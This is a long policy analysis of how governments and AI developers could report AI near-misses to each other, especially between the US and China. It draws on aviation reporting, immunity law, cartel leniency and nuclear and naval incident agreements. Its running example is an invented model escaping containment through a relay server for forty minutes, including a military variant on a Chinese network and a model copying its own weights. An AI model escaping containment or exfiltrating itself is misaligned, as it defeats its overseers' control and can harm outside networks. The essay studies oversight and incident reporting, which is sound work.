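Foreign airlines most urgently needed to know whether something was wrong with the 737-800. Chinese investigators said they had found no fault in the aircraft, and the American engineers had seen the recorder data. Other airlines did not receive information about what happened in the cockpit. If a pilot did cause the crash, they might have learned something from that information about how to monitor pilots' health or who should be alone at the controls. Annex 13 therefore helped to answer whether the aircraft was at fault, but it could not make China disclose what happened in the cockpit, which was politically difficult.

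The release may also discourage other governments from sharing information. A Chinese official deciding whether to tell Washington about an AI near-miss could reasonably worry that an American agency would eventually have to publish it. The United States can classify information that a foreign government provides in confidence, which would protect it better than the two-year rule. The two governments would need to agree on how to protect the information before the first report, as Annex 19 recognizes.

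### What would work for AI

NASA receives reports from pilots at more than 200 airlines and other operators, many of which do similar work, so a report without a name could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name protects it much less. An AI reporting system would also receive far fewer reports, so its analysts would have to study them one at a time, as smaller aviation systems do, rather than rely on trends across thousands.

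Aviation reports are useful abroad because countries use much of the same equipment. A fault in the Boeing 737 matters in both China and the United States, and passengers from each country fly on the other's planes. AI developers have less in common because each trains its own models, but their engineers often use the same open-source software. A warning about the relay server in the invented case would therefore be useful in both countries, and the sender wouldn't have to disclose that a model had escaped.

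The incentive to report is harder to copy. A commenter on Accascina's article pointed out that controllers can see a plane's position without a report from the pilot, while nobody outside an AI company has a similar view of its tests. A waiver gives a company little reason to report something it doesn't expect anyone to discover. Accascina worries that a proposed reporting system for AI, the Linux Foundation's Shared AI Findings Exchange, would admit governments only as observers and has no independent public body in the role that NASA plays for pilots. He wants individual reports to stay confidential but their lessons to be public by default. That would probably work for the relay server once developers had fixed it, but not for a report whose main lesson is what a new model can do.

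Military secrets rarely come up in civil aviation, partly because the rules exclude the flights most likely to involve them. China's regulation on investigations leaves military and police flights to a separate process, and it excludes research and production test flights made before an aircraft is delivered. An AI agreement that also excluded tests would not cover the attack on Hugging Face or the forty-minute escape.

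## Immunity, safe harbor and amnesty for those who report themselves

The FAA's waiver spares a pilot a fine or suspension, but it doesn't stop a passenger from suing. A company with a near-miss to report would also want to know exactly what a promise of protection covers. People use the names of four protections loosely, although each protects against something different.

Suppose a federal rule forbids developers from letting an unreleased model reach an outside network, so the company in the invented example has broken the law. Suppose also that the owner of the outside network learns of the forty minutes from the company's report, spends $200,000 checking its systems and wants the company to reimburse it.

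| Protection | What it bars | What the regulator could still do | What the network's owner could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use immunity | Using the report as evidence against the company and, in the wider form, using anything the report led to | Penalize the company on independent evidence, such as a complaint that arrived before the report | Sue, and demand the company's logs |
| Transactional immunity | Any prosecution for the escape, whatever the evidence | Prosecute a different escape | Sue |
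| Safe harbor | The consequences that the rule lists, for those who meet its conditions | Penalize the company if it missed a condition, such as a deadline | Sue, unless the rule also covers private claims |
| Amnesty | Punishment for past breaches disclosed within a set period | Penalize the next escape | Sue |

A shareholder would be in a similar position to the network's owner. If the company had told investors that its models could not get out, the shareholder could sue over the misleading statement whatever the regulator had promised. A foreign government could use the report however it liked, because none of these protections binds it.

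### Kastigar and the limits of use immunity

The leading American case on use immunity is the Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). According to the encyclopedia entry *Kastigar v. United States*, prosecutors wanted witnesses to testify before a grand jury about unnecessary dental work for men trying to avoid the draft. The witnesses had immunity under a 1970 law but refused to answer, arguing that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination entitled them to full transactional immunity.

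They had some support in an 1892 decision, in which the Court rejected a law that protected only a witness's own words, because prosecutors could still use those words to find other evidence. Congress responded in 1893 with transactional immunity, which was the usual federal form until 1970. The 1970 law bars prosecutors from using the testimony or any evidence derived from it, directly or indirectly, but allows them to bring a case on other evidence. The Court ruled 5–2 that this protection was enough. It also required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

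If an engineer testified about the relay server under this kind of immunity, prosecutors could not use her testimony, or any server logs it led them to, against her. They could still use logs they already had, and they could prosecute her for lying.

The burden of proof can be very hard to meet. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress on television in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his immunized testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The more widely a near-miss report circulates, the closer derivative-use immunity comes to a full pardon. Prosecutors can reduce this problem by sealing the evidence they already hold before the witness testifies. An AI regulator could similarly have companies file sealed copies of their test logs before anyone reads the report.

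The immunity upheld in *Kastigar* does not protect the company, because American corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The 1970 law also applies only to compelled testimony, and it limits the use of that testimony only in criminal cases. A company that volunteers a report therefore needs a separate promise of protection from Congress or an agency.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

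The closest existing American promise of protection is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also contains the antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. A stopgap keeps the Act in force only until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The Act lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025 and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that Congress made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry, but a company deciding whether to share during a lapse could not have counted on that. A longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul wants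 it to limit how officials deal with social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The act protects companies that share defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details of attacks and weaknesses. Under the U.S. Code, sharing them with the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, and agencies must not release them in response to public-records requests. Another section, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over the sharing if the company followed the law's procedures, but it does not create a duty to share.

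These protections suit a company reporting an attack on itself better than one reporting its own misconduct. The bar on regulatory use covers a company's *lawful* activities, so it offers little to one that has broken a rule. Agencies may also use the information to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, so a developer that reported its model breaking into somebody else's server might be helping prosecutors build a case against it. The server's owner could still sue over the break-in, though not over the company's decision to report it.

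The results are mixed. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) examined the automated exchange that the government runs under the act. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators they shared fell sharply in 2022 after one federal agency stopped contributing, then rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but a single company supplied 89% of the 2024 indicators in the public collection. Legal protection did not change in those years, so it isn't enough to keep participants sharing.

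The exchange is only one channel, however. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) credits the act with the growth of industry groups that share threat intelligence, and cites a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the act expire could cut sharing by 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the paper and runs such a group, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. That is some evidence against the staffer's estimate, though the lapses were short and companies may have expected Congress to renew the law. Everyone in an AI reporting scheme would be a newcomer, so the scheme might suffer more if its protections were only temporary.

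### Cartels and export controls

Antitrust enforcers have the best-known program for people who confess. It covers cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Under a leniency policy that the U.S. Justice Department revised in 1993, the first company to confess can escape prosecution entirely, a form of transactional immunity. The company must report promptly, stop taking part, cooperate fully and try to compensate its victims. It must not have coerced others or led the cartel. If it comes forward before an investigation has begun, its employees who cooperate are protected too.

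The department has said that applications rose from about one a year before 1993 to more than one a month afterwards. Economists have found that the number of cartels it uncovered rose after the change and then fell below the earlier level. This pattern would be expected if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that remain secret.

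Victims can still sue a successful applicant. Under a 2004 law, an applicant that helps the victims with their case pays only for the harm it caused, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel. But applications fell in many countries after 2015, and lawyers often blame the growing risk of private claims. An AI program that offered protection only from regulators could have the same problem.

Leniency for cartels works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer whose model escapes has no accomplices, so it doesn't have that reason to hurry. Lawmakers could create some of the same pressure by requiring outside testers and cloud providers to report escapes they see. A company that expected its testing contractor to report within a week would have a good reason to report sooner.

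Export controls are a closer parallel, since a single company can break them by mistake and be the only one to know. The Commerce Department's guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty for companies that disclose violations voluntarily. To qualify, a company has to come forward before the government learns of the violation from someone else, and it normally has 180 days after its first notice to submit a full account. Most disclosures end in a warning or no action. Since 2024, a company that deliberately conceals a significant violation can also face a heavier penalty. An AI regulator could likewise reduce penalties for disclosure and increase them for concealment.

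The Justice Department has its own policy for criminal violations. In 2024 it declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a biochemicals company that had disclosed illegal shipments to China soon after hiring outside lawyers to investigate. A salesperson at the company and a customer pleaded guilty. This seems fair if the salesperson deceived the company, but it might worry a safety engineer. If only the company is protected, its managers can earn leniency by blaming an employee, so employees will be slower to tell them about mistakes. An AI safe harbor should therefore cover the people who report internally as well as the company.

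### Proposals for AI

Demand for an AI scheme is fairly clear. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Information and incident sharing came second, behind a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times, the office listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options.

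The proposals protect different people, and few would clearly cover a developer that reports its own near-miss:

- Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary federal hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not enforce rules. It would accept near-misses, and a contributor could reveal its identity to the hub's staff alone. Contributors might also get better access to other people's reports. But staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and the proposal says only that steps "should be taken to minimize retribution".
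- CNAS would extend the 2015 act to AI. Its main example is sharing evidence of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another company's. It names Chinese laboratories as culprits, so this extension would protect reports about China rather than reports that Washington might send there.
- Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators, who can face legal trouble for probing a model without permission. These would help outsiders find near-misses but would not protect a developer that disclosed one.
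- A federal AI task force discussed on November 12, 2026 how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those organizations would be reporting as victims.

The hub is the most promising of these for near-misses, but Congress would need to replace its vague assurance with a definite rule. For example, a developer that reported an escape within 72 hours could be immune from fines for that escape, and no agency could use the report as evidence. The developer would lose this protection if it had acted deliberately, concealed facts or failed to fix the fault.

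### Does immunity shelter negligence?

Critics of such a rule can argue that a company that is never penalized for its escapes has less reason to prevent them. How much less depends on how often the regulator would have found out without the company's report.

Suppose better containment costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 30% to 10%. The fine for an escape is $20 million. If the regulator discovers 80% of escapes, better containment saves the company 0.2 × 0.8 × $20 million = $3.2 million a year in expected fines, which is more than it costs. Full immunity for reported escapes removes that saving, so a company that cares only about fines will stop paying for the better containment. But if the regulator discovers only 5% of escapes, the saving is $0.2 million, and the company would not have bought the better containment even without immunity. Immunity then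 does not weaken containment, and the regulator at least learns about the escapes.

Escapes inside a laboratory are probably closer to the second case, so the objection is weaker for them than for accidents that everyone can see. If the protection excludes events that harm someone, it will not cover most of those visible accidents. Requiring a company to fix the fault means it still faces a consequence after reporting an escape. A limit on repeat claims, such as the FAA's five-year rule, would stop a careless company from claiming protection for the same failure every month, and a short reporting deadline prevents it from waiting to see whether a journalist has the story.

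These exclusions can leave companies unsure whether they are protected. If lawmakers exclude "gross negligence", for instance, a company has to wait for a court to decide what the phrase means, and the companies with the worst near-misses will have the most doubt. Excluding only deliberate acts and actual harm would be clearer, but it would also protect some very careless companies.

The best reply to the objection may be to protect the report but not the underlying facts. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Courts cannot admit as evidence a report made under that law, or documents created only to prepare it, but plaintiffs can still obtain the original logs and emails. The network's owner could therefore prove its case with the same evidence it would have had if the company hadn't reported. However, the report may alert the owner that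 it has grounds to sue, and no rule of evidence can remove that risk. The rule implementing the law has missed its October 2025 deadline, so this compromise hasn't yet had a proper test.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

A company can ask a court to enforce a promise of immunity, but a government that reports to its rival cannot, so it must judge how other governments are likely to react. South Korea faced this problem in August 2004, when it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, about experiments it should have declared years earlier.

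South Korea acknowledged that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. It also acknowledged that scientists had made uranium metal without declaring it and, in 1982, had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

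The disclosure was only partly voluntary. South Korea had just brought into force the Additional Protocol, an agreement that required it to declare more of its nuclear research and admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors had also found traces of plutonium years before, and South Korea had refused their request to visit the laser laboratory. Like a pilot who knows that radar has recorded the flight, South Korea had reason to think it would be found out.

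In November 2004, the chair of the IAEA's 35-government board called South Korea's failures to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were small, that the country had cooperated and corrected its declarations, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, which would have required a report to the UN Security Council. South Korea faced no sanctions, and in 2008 the agency concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

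Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's inspections department at the time, later argued that the board should have found non-compliance. In his view, the board set a bad precedent by basing its decision on politics rather than the facts. Iran, whose own undeclared work the board was also considering, complained of a double standard. North Korea used the experiments as a reason to delay talks on its weapons. The South Korean and Iranian cases were not equivalent, because Iran had concealed much more, for much longer. But South Korea was an American ally, and a government without such an alliance could not be sure of the same treatment.

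The board had a better option, which it had used that March after Libya admitted a secret weapons program and agreed to dismantle it. The board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but for information only, and praised its cooperation. This put the breach on record without punishing Libya for confessing. Two governments could similarly agree to record an AI near-miss as a failure and take no action over it.

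### What a promise between rivals could rest on

A promise not to sanction a reporting government is fairly easy to check, because sanctions are public. If Washington responded to a Chinese near-miss report by blacklisting the laboratory, Beijing would know at once and could stop reporting. Such a promise could also be enough to make reporting worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, a government that sent the redacted report and got nothing in return gained 3 and lost 4, of which 2 was diplomatic damage. If the promise cut that damage to 0.5, the total loss would fall to 2.5, less than the gain.

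The American president could not guarantee all of this alone. He can direct federal agencies, but Congress can still pass sanctions and state attorneys general can still sue. He would have to limit the promise to what the executive branch controls, and the Chinese government would need to know that limit in advance. China's leaders could bind more of their own system, but outsiders would have more trouble confirming that they had.

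A promise not to *exploit* a disclosure is much weaker, because the reporting government may never find out that its rival broke it. A later intrusion is hard to trace to a specific disclosure, which is another reason to report a weakness only after fixing it.

The two governments could also turn the IAEA board's reasons for leniency into written criteria agreed in advance. A near-miss would qualify if it had done no serious harm and had stopped, and if the reporting government supplied a correction and answered reasonable questions. The exchange could begin with an amnesty, since South Korea made its disclosure when a new agreement required a fresh declaration. Each government might have six months to report earlier near-misses without the other complaining that it hadn't reported them at the time.

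A long-term promise may not survive a change of circumstances. Libya's government fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, and North Korea said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A government that reports one AI escape gives up far less than one that surrenders a weapons program, so it needs far less trust in its rival. Promises that cover one report at a time would also be easier to believe than a permanent guarantee, because each government could see how its rival treated the last report before sending the next.

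## Secrecy law and near-misses in military and intelligence programs

Suppose the forty-minute escape had happened in a military program. Officers are testing whether a model could shut down a Chinese port, using a copy of the port's computers on a secret network. The model gets out and stays on a real Chinese network until the monitoring stops it. China would need a warning much more than in the commercial version, because its operators might mistake the traffic for an attack. But a full report would reveal to Beijing that the American military was preparing to attack its ports, and how. The near-misses that could do the most harm tend to involve weapons, spying or hacking, and governments keep programs in those areas most secret.

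### How a commercial model becomes part of a secret program

American officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it and they reasonably expect its release to damage national security. President Obama's 2009 executive order sets three levels, which are confidential for "damage", secret for "serious damage" and top secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The information must also fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems related to national security. Near-miss reports generally contain this kind of information. The order forbids officials to classify anything in order to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. But an embarrassing escape usually reveals a real weakness too, so an official who wants to hide it seldom has to break that rule.

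A company's own near-misses stay outside this system until it starts working for the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). By the end of August 2026 its AI portal offered models from three of the four companies (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). After months of security testing, ChatGPT was approved only for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

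For secret work, a contractor copies the model onto a classified network, where the government can train it further on secret data and connect it to secret tools. After that, the model's logs and failures are usually classified. By September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying frontier models tuned for military use and was about to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

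When a near-miss happens in a classified program, the developer's own safety engineers may be unable to read the model's logs unless they have security clearances. If the government changes suppliers, the new supplier may not learn what went wrong with the previous one's model. Secrecy can also delay reports about the commercial product. If the public and classified versions share a weakness, reporting it exposes both, and officials may ask the company to wait. Outsiders know little about these arrangements. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

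### Exemptions for defense and national security

Most AI rules stop where military and intelligence work begins.

| Rules | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | National defense; members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from lawful activity of the federal government; any duty that strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
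| White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI (April 2025) | AI that forms part of a national security system |
| China's Data Security Law | Military data, for which the Central Military Commission makes separate rules |

Because of the word "exclusively" in the European act, a general-purpose model that a company sells to both banks and armies is still covered as a commercial product. The company might have to tell EU regulators if the model copied out its own weights during a commercial test, but it might have no such duty if the same fault occurred on a secret military network.

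### What happens inside the American system

The American military normally runs two investigations after a serious accident. Safety investigators try to find the cause quickly. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those witnesses' statements to discipline anyone. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence for publication, compensation claims and possible punishment. This arrangement works much like use immunity, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing the safety investigators' reasoning. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Air Force could withhold confidential witness statements from a public-records request.

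It could work well for AI, but the services grade mishaps mainly by injury and cost, so a model's escape that hurt nobody and broke nothing would rank near the bottom. Commanders can also report lesser events, but someone first has to see the model's odd behavior as a safety matter rather than a security breach or a disappointing test.

Useful lessons are occasionally made public despite secrecy. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Two years later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings. The summary was only a few pages long, but it disclosed that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Any country with automated air defenses, including Russia and China, could have used that lesson, and an attacker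 would have gained very little from it.

An intelligence employee or contractor who thinks an agency is hiding something can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. This process suits flagrant abuses and lawbreaking better than a strange test result. It also depends on employees trusting the watchdogs, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

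Agencies must also keep the intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence failures, but they could argue that a near-miss isn't a failure. Other rules try to prevent accidents. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use. In October 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI in national security systems and to keep an inventory of it. These rules send information to senior officials, but none creates a channel to a rival.

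Military and intelligence programs produce some documents that a government could share without describing any system. Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing the procedures for testing and approving military AI or, to reveal even less, the names of the officials who must approve worrying capabilities. A rival that knew these procedures could better judge a later claim that an event was unauthorized.

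### What is known about China

Much less is known about the Chinese system. The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which has its own bodies for discipline, auditing and legal affairs. They have published nothing that shows how they would investigate an AI near-miss, whether they would protect witnesses, or whether they would tell civilian officials. Chinese military tenders from 2025 asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer, so models probably move from companies into secret programs in a similar way in both countries.

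Past accidents provide a little evidence of how China reports military failures. In 2003, all 70 people aboard the Chinese submarine 361 died during an exercise. China announced the deaths about two weeks later, blamed a mechanical fault, and soon removed the navy's commander and political commissar. It never published a full account. In 2024, American officials said that a new Chinese submarine had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan, which China did not confirm. China may investigate such accidents thoroughly in private. But an American official waiting for a Chinese report of a military near-miss could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened, officers had hidden the event from Beijing, or Beijing had chosen not to disclose it. The 2003 dismissals would also have given officers a reason to hide bad news.

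### Laws against telling a foreign government

Secrecy laws in both countries bar nearly everyone except the government itself from telling a foreign state about a military near-miss. An American engineer who sent classified details to Beijing could go to prison under the Espionage Act. The president can declassify the same details or authorize officials to share them while they remain secret. A 1999 law also forbids Pentagon exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk by exposing, among other things, surveillance operations, advanced capabilities or classified information. A short notice that an accident has happened probably wouldn't create that risk, but a meeting of engineers to discuss the cause might. The law exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work, and Congress could add a similar exemption for notices of AI accidents.

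Export controls apply even to unclassified information. The State Department regulates technical data about weapons and normally refuses licenses to send it to China. The Commerce Department regulates technology with both civilian and military uses, but its rules generally don't cover information that a company publishes freely. An engineer might therefore be allowed to publish an unclassified lesson from a near-miss but need a license to email it to a Chinese laboratory.

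Chinese law leaves more doubt about what is forbidden. The State Secrets Law covers defense and some science and technology, and since May 2024 it has required agencies to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive but not classified. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends to documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if nobody has classified them. Under the Data Security Law, an organization needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency, and "important data" may need a security assessment before it goes abroad. A Chinese researcher could not be sure that describing a failed test to an American colleague was legal, even if the test was civilian. In either country, a notice would therefore have to come from senior leaders, and in China even an informal conversation would probably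 need permission.

### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union made such an arrangement in 1971. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each government may send or request information if it thinks this warranted. The agreement does not require either government to explain the cause, name the weapon or allow an inspection.

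Neither government used the agreement to tell the other about the two best-known false alarms. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and showed a large Soviet missile attack. The United States scrambled fighters and put missile crews on alert before officers recognized the mistake. The Soviet government learned of the false alarm from the press. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter, and the American government sent a dismissive reply. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the story became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Lawyers could argue that the agreement covered neither event, because the American system had not detected any object and officers in both cases had recognized the mistake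 before anyone launched a missile. Each government also decided for itself whether an event had created a risk of war, so even one that had narrowly avoided disaster could say there had been no risk.

In October 1986 an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads, in the Atlantic near Bermuda. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Reagan a message about it two hours before the state news agency reported the fire. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or a release of radiation. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for October 4 repeats the reassurance and adds, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Chernobyl reactor had exploded that April, and Soviet secrecy about it had been very damaging.

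The submarine sank on October 6. Politburo minutes published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that some of the Soviet leaders who had approved the notice feared the Americans would salvage parts of the submarine and learn how it worked. This was reasonable, because the CIA had raised part of another Soviet submarine in 1974. The head of the navy told them that K-219's design was out of date and would not interest the Americans. Gorbachev reported that Reagan had thanked them for the information. Gorbachev also proposed telling the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the convention on nuclear accidents that governments had signed a week earlier left notice of weapon accidents voluntary.

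The notice worked well. Washington offered help, and the two leaders met in Iceland a few days later as planned. But this was an easy case. The fire was near the American coast, where the United States would probably have noticed it, the design was old, and both leaders badly wanted the summit to succeed. The notice may also have been too reassuring. Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that Russia's ambassador to Washington later confirmed a real danger of an uncontrolled attack on three American cities. He was speaking at the premiere of a film about the accident, so this may not have been a careful assessment. An American admiral had agreed at the time that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or contamination, but Reagan could not check the Soviet assurance when he received it.

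Messages about missile launches have proved more durable. The 1971 agreement also requires advance notice of some test launches, and under a later protocol, these notices go through a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centers can also carry messages unrelated to any treaty, and staff test the line every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023). Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia continued to share information about launches after it invaded Ukraine. An unannounced launch could be very dangerous. Announcing one also reveals little, because the other side's satellites would see the missile anyway, whereas few AI near-misses are as visible.

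### Encounters at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The agreement their navies signed in May 1972 bans simulated attacks and requires ships to use standard signals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides must also pass information about incidents through naval attachés in each capital and meet every year. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to the practical subject and the lack of political attention.

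The navies' agreement leaves out the subjects that would have been hardest to discuss. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines, whose positions both navies keep secret.

The annual IncSea meetings continued even when US-Soviet relations were very bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of several violations against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings (Winkler 2022,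 *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

Both navies changed their behavior in response to complaints. In 1983 the Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet forces had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans objected. The Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though he was praising his own service's agreement, and other things may have contributed to the decline. The agreement has not prevented all dangerous passes. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew very low past an American destroyer in the Baltic. But the two navies were still meeting in May 2021 to review the past year's encounters, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

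Complaints about encounters at sea reveal very little, because both crews saw what happened. The two sides can argue over photographs and positions without explaining how any equipment works. The closest parallel in AI is a drone or crewless ship that behaves dangerously near the other side's forces. Shoker and colleagues report that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for such cases. It could probably work in much the same way, with the operator only having to state whether a person had intended the maneuver. It would not help with an AI escape that only one government knows about.

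### The debate over weapon locks

Governments have also considered sharing safety devices with their rivals. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained in a public speech what the locks were for, but not how to build them, partly so that Moscow would hear of the idea.

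The main argument for sharing was that locks on Soviet weapons would make the United States itself safer, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The main argument against it was that the details might help someone defeat the American locks or reveal how American warheads worked. A rival with better locks might also feel safe keeping more weapons ready to fire. The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, but it had good reasons to control its weapons anyway, so the speech may have made little difference.

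A principle is much easier to share than a device. American officials considered helping China with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s and decided against it. After 2001 they helped Pakistan secure its weapons but did not share their own locks, and some Pakistanis feared that American devices would contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. A Chinese laboratory that received American containment software might have the same fear, but it could accept a sentence of advice, such as "remove relay servers from test networks", without trusting whoever wrote it.

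RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to suggest that the United States might again want, for its own sake, to make its competitors safer without advancing their capabilities. The paper says it may therefore be better to discuss risk management or incident reporting than technical matters. This is good advice for choosing a subject, but an incident report can quickly become technical, and it stays safe only if both governments agree on how much it will explain.

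### Notices that leave out the system

In the port example, Washington could send a notice like the one about K-219: "An automated system under our control entered a network in your country at 03:10 today. Nobody ordered this. We stopped it at 03:50, and it had no connection to any weapon." The statement that nobody ordered it would also be relevant to the 2026 understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Because the notice leaves out the model, target and flaw, it can't help Chinese engineers prevent a similar escape, but it may stop Chinese commanders from retaliating.

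Whether it does depends on how often they expect such notices to be lies. Suppose they see the traffic and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. They expect Washington to send a notice 90% of the time after an accident, and to send a false one 30% of the time after an attack. Then:

P(attack | notice) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

If they expect a false notice 90% of the time, a real one leaves the estimate at 30%. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a notice is more believable if the government has already disclosed a weakness in its system, because it can then more credibly blame that weakness when something goes wrong. Such disclosure is difficult for secret systems, since even allies sometimes hesitate to share information that might reveal how a military capability works.

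Intelligence agencies already write warnings that leave out their sources, and they have sent some to rivals. In December 2017 President Putin thanked President Trump for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St. Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert. Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Russia might have ignored a more detailed warning too, but whether a recipient acts on a short notice depends almost entirely on its opinion of the sender.

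A quick notice can also be wrong. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. American officials first said the plane was descending and outside the commercial air corridor, but the Navy's own investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. A government should therefore limit its first message to what it has confirmed, even if that means leaving out a reassurance it would like to give. In the port example, officials could be sure within minutes that they had cut the connection, but they might need days to find out whether the model had left a copy of itself behind.

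## Removing identity and capability from a report

To send more than a bare notice but less than the full account of the forty-minute escape, officials can delete fields, replace exact entries with broad categories, delay the report, or publish only totals.

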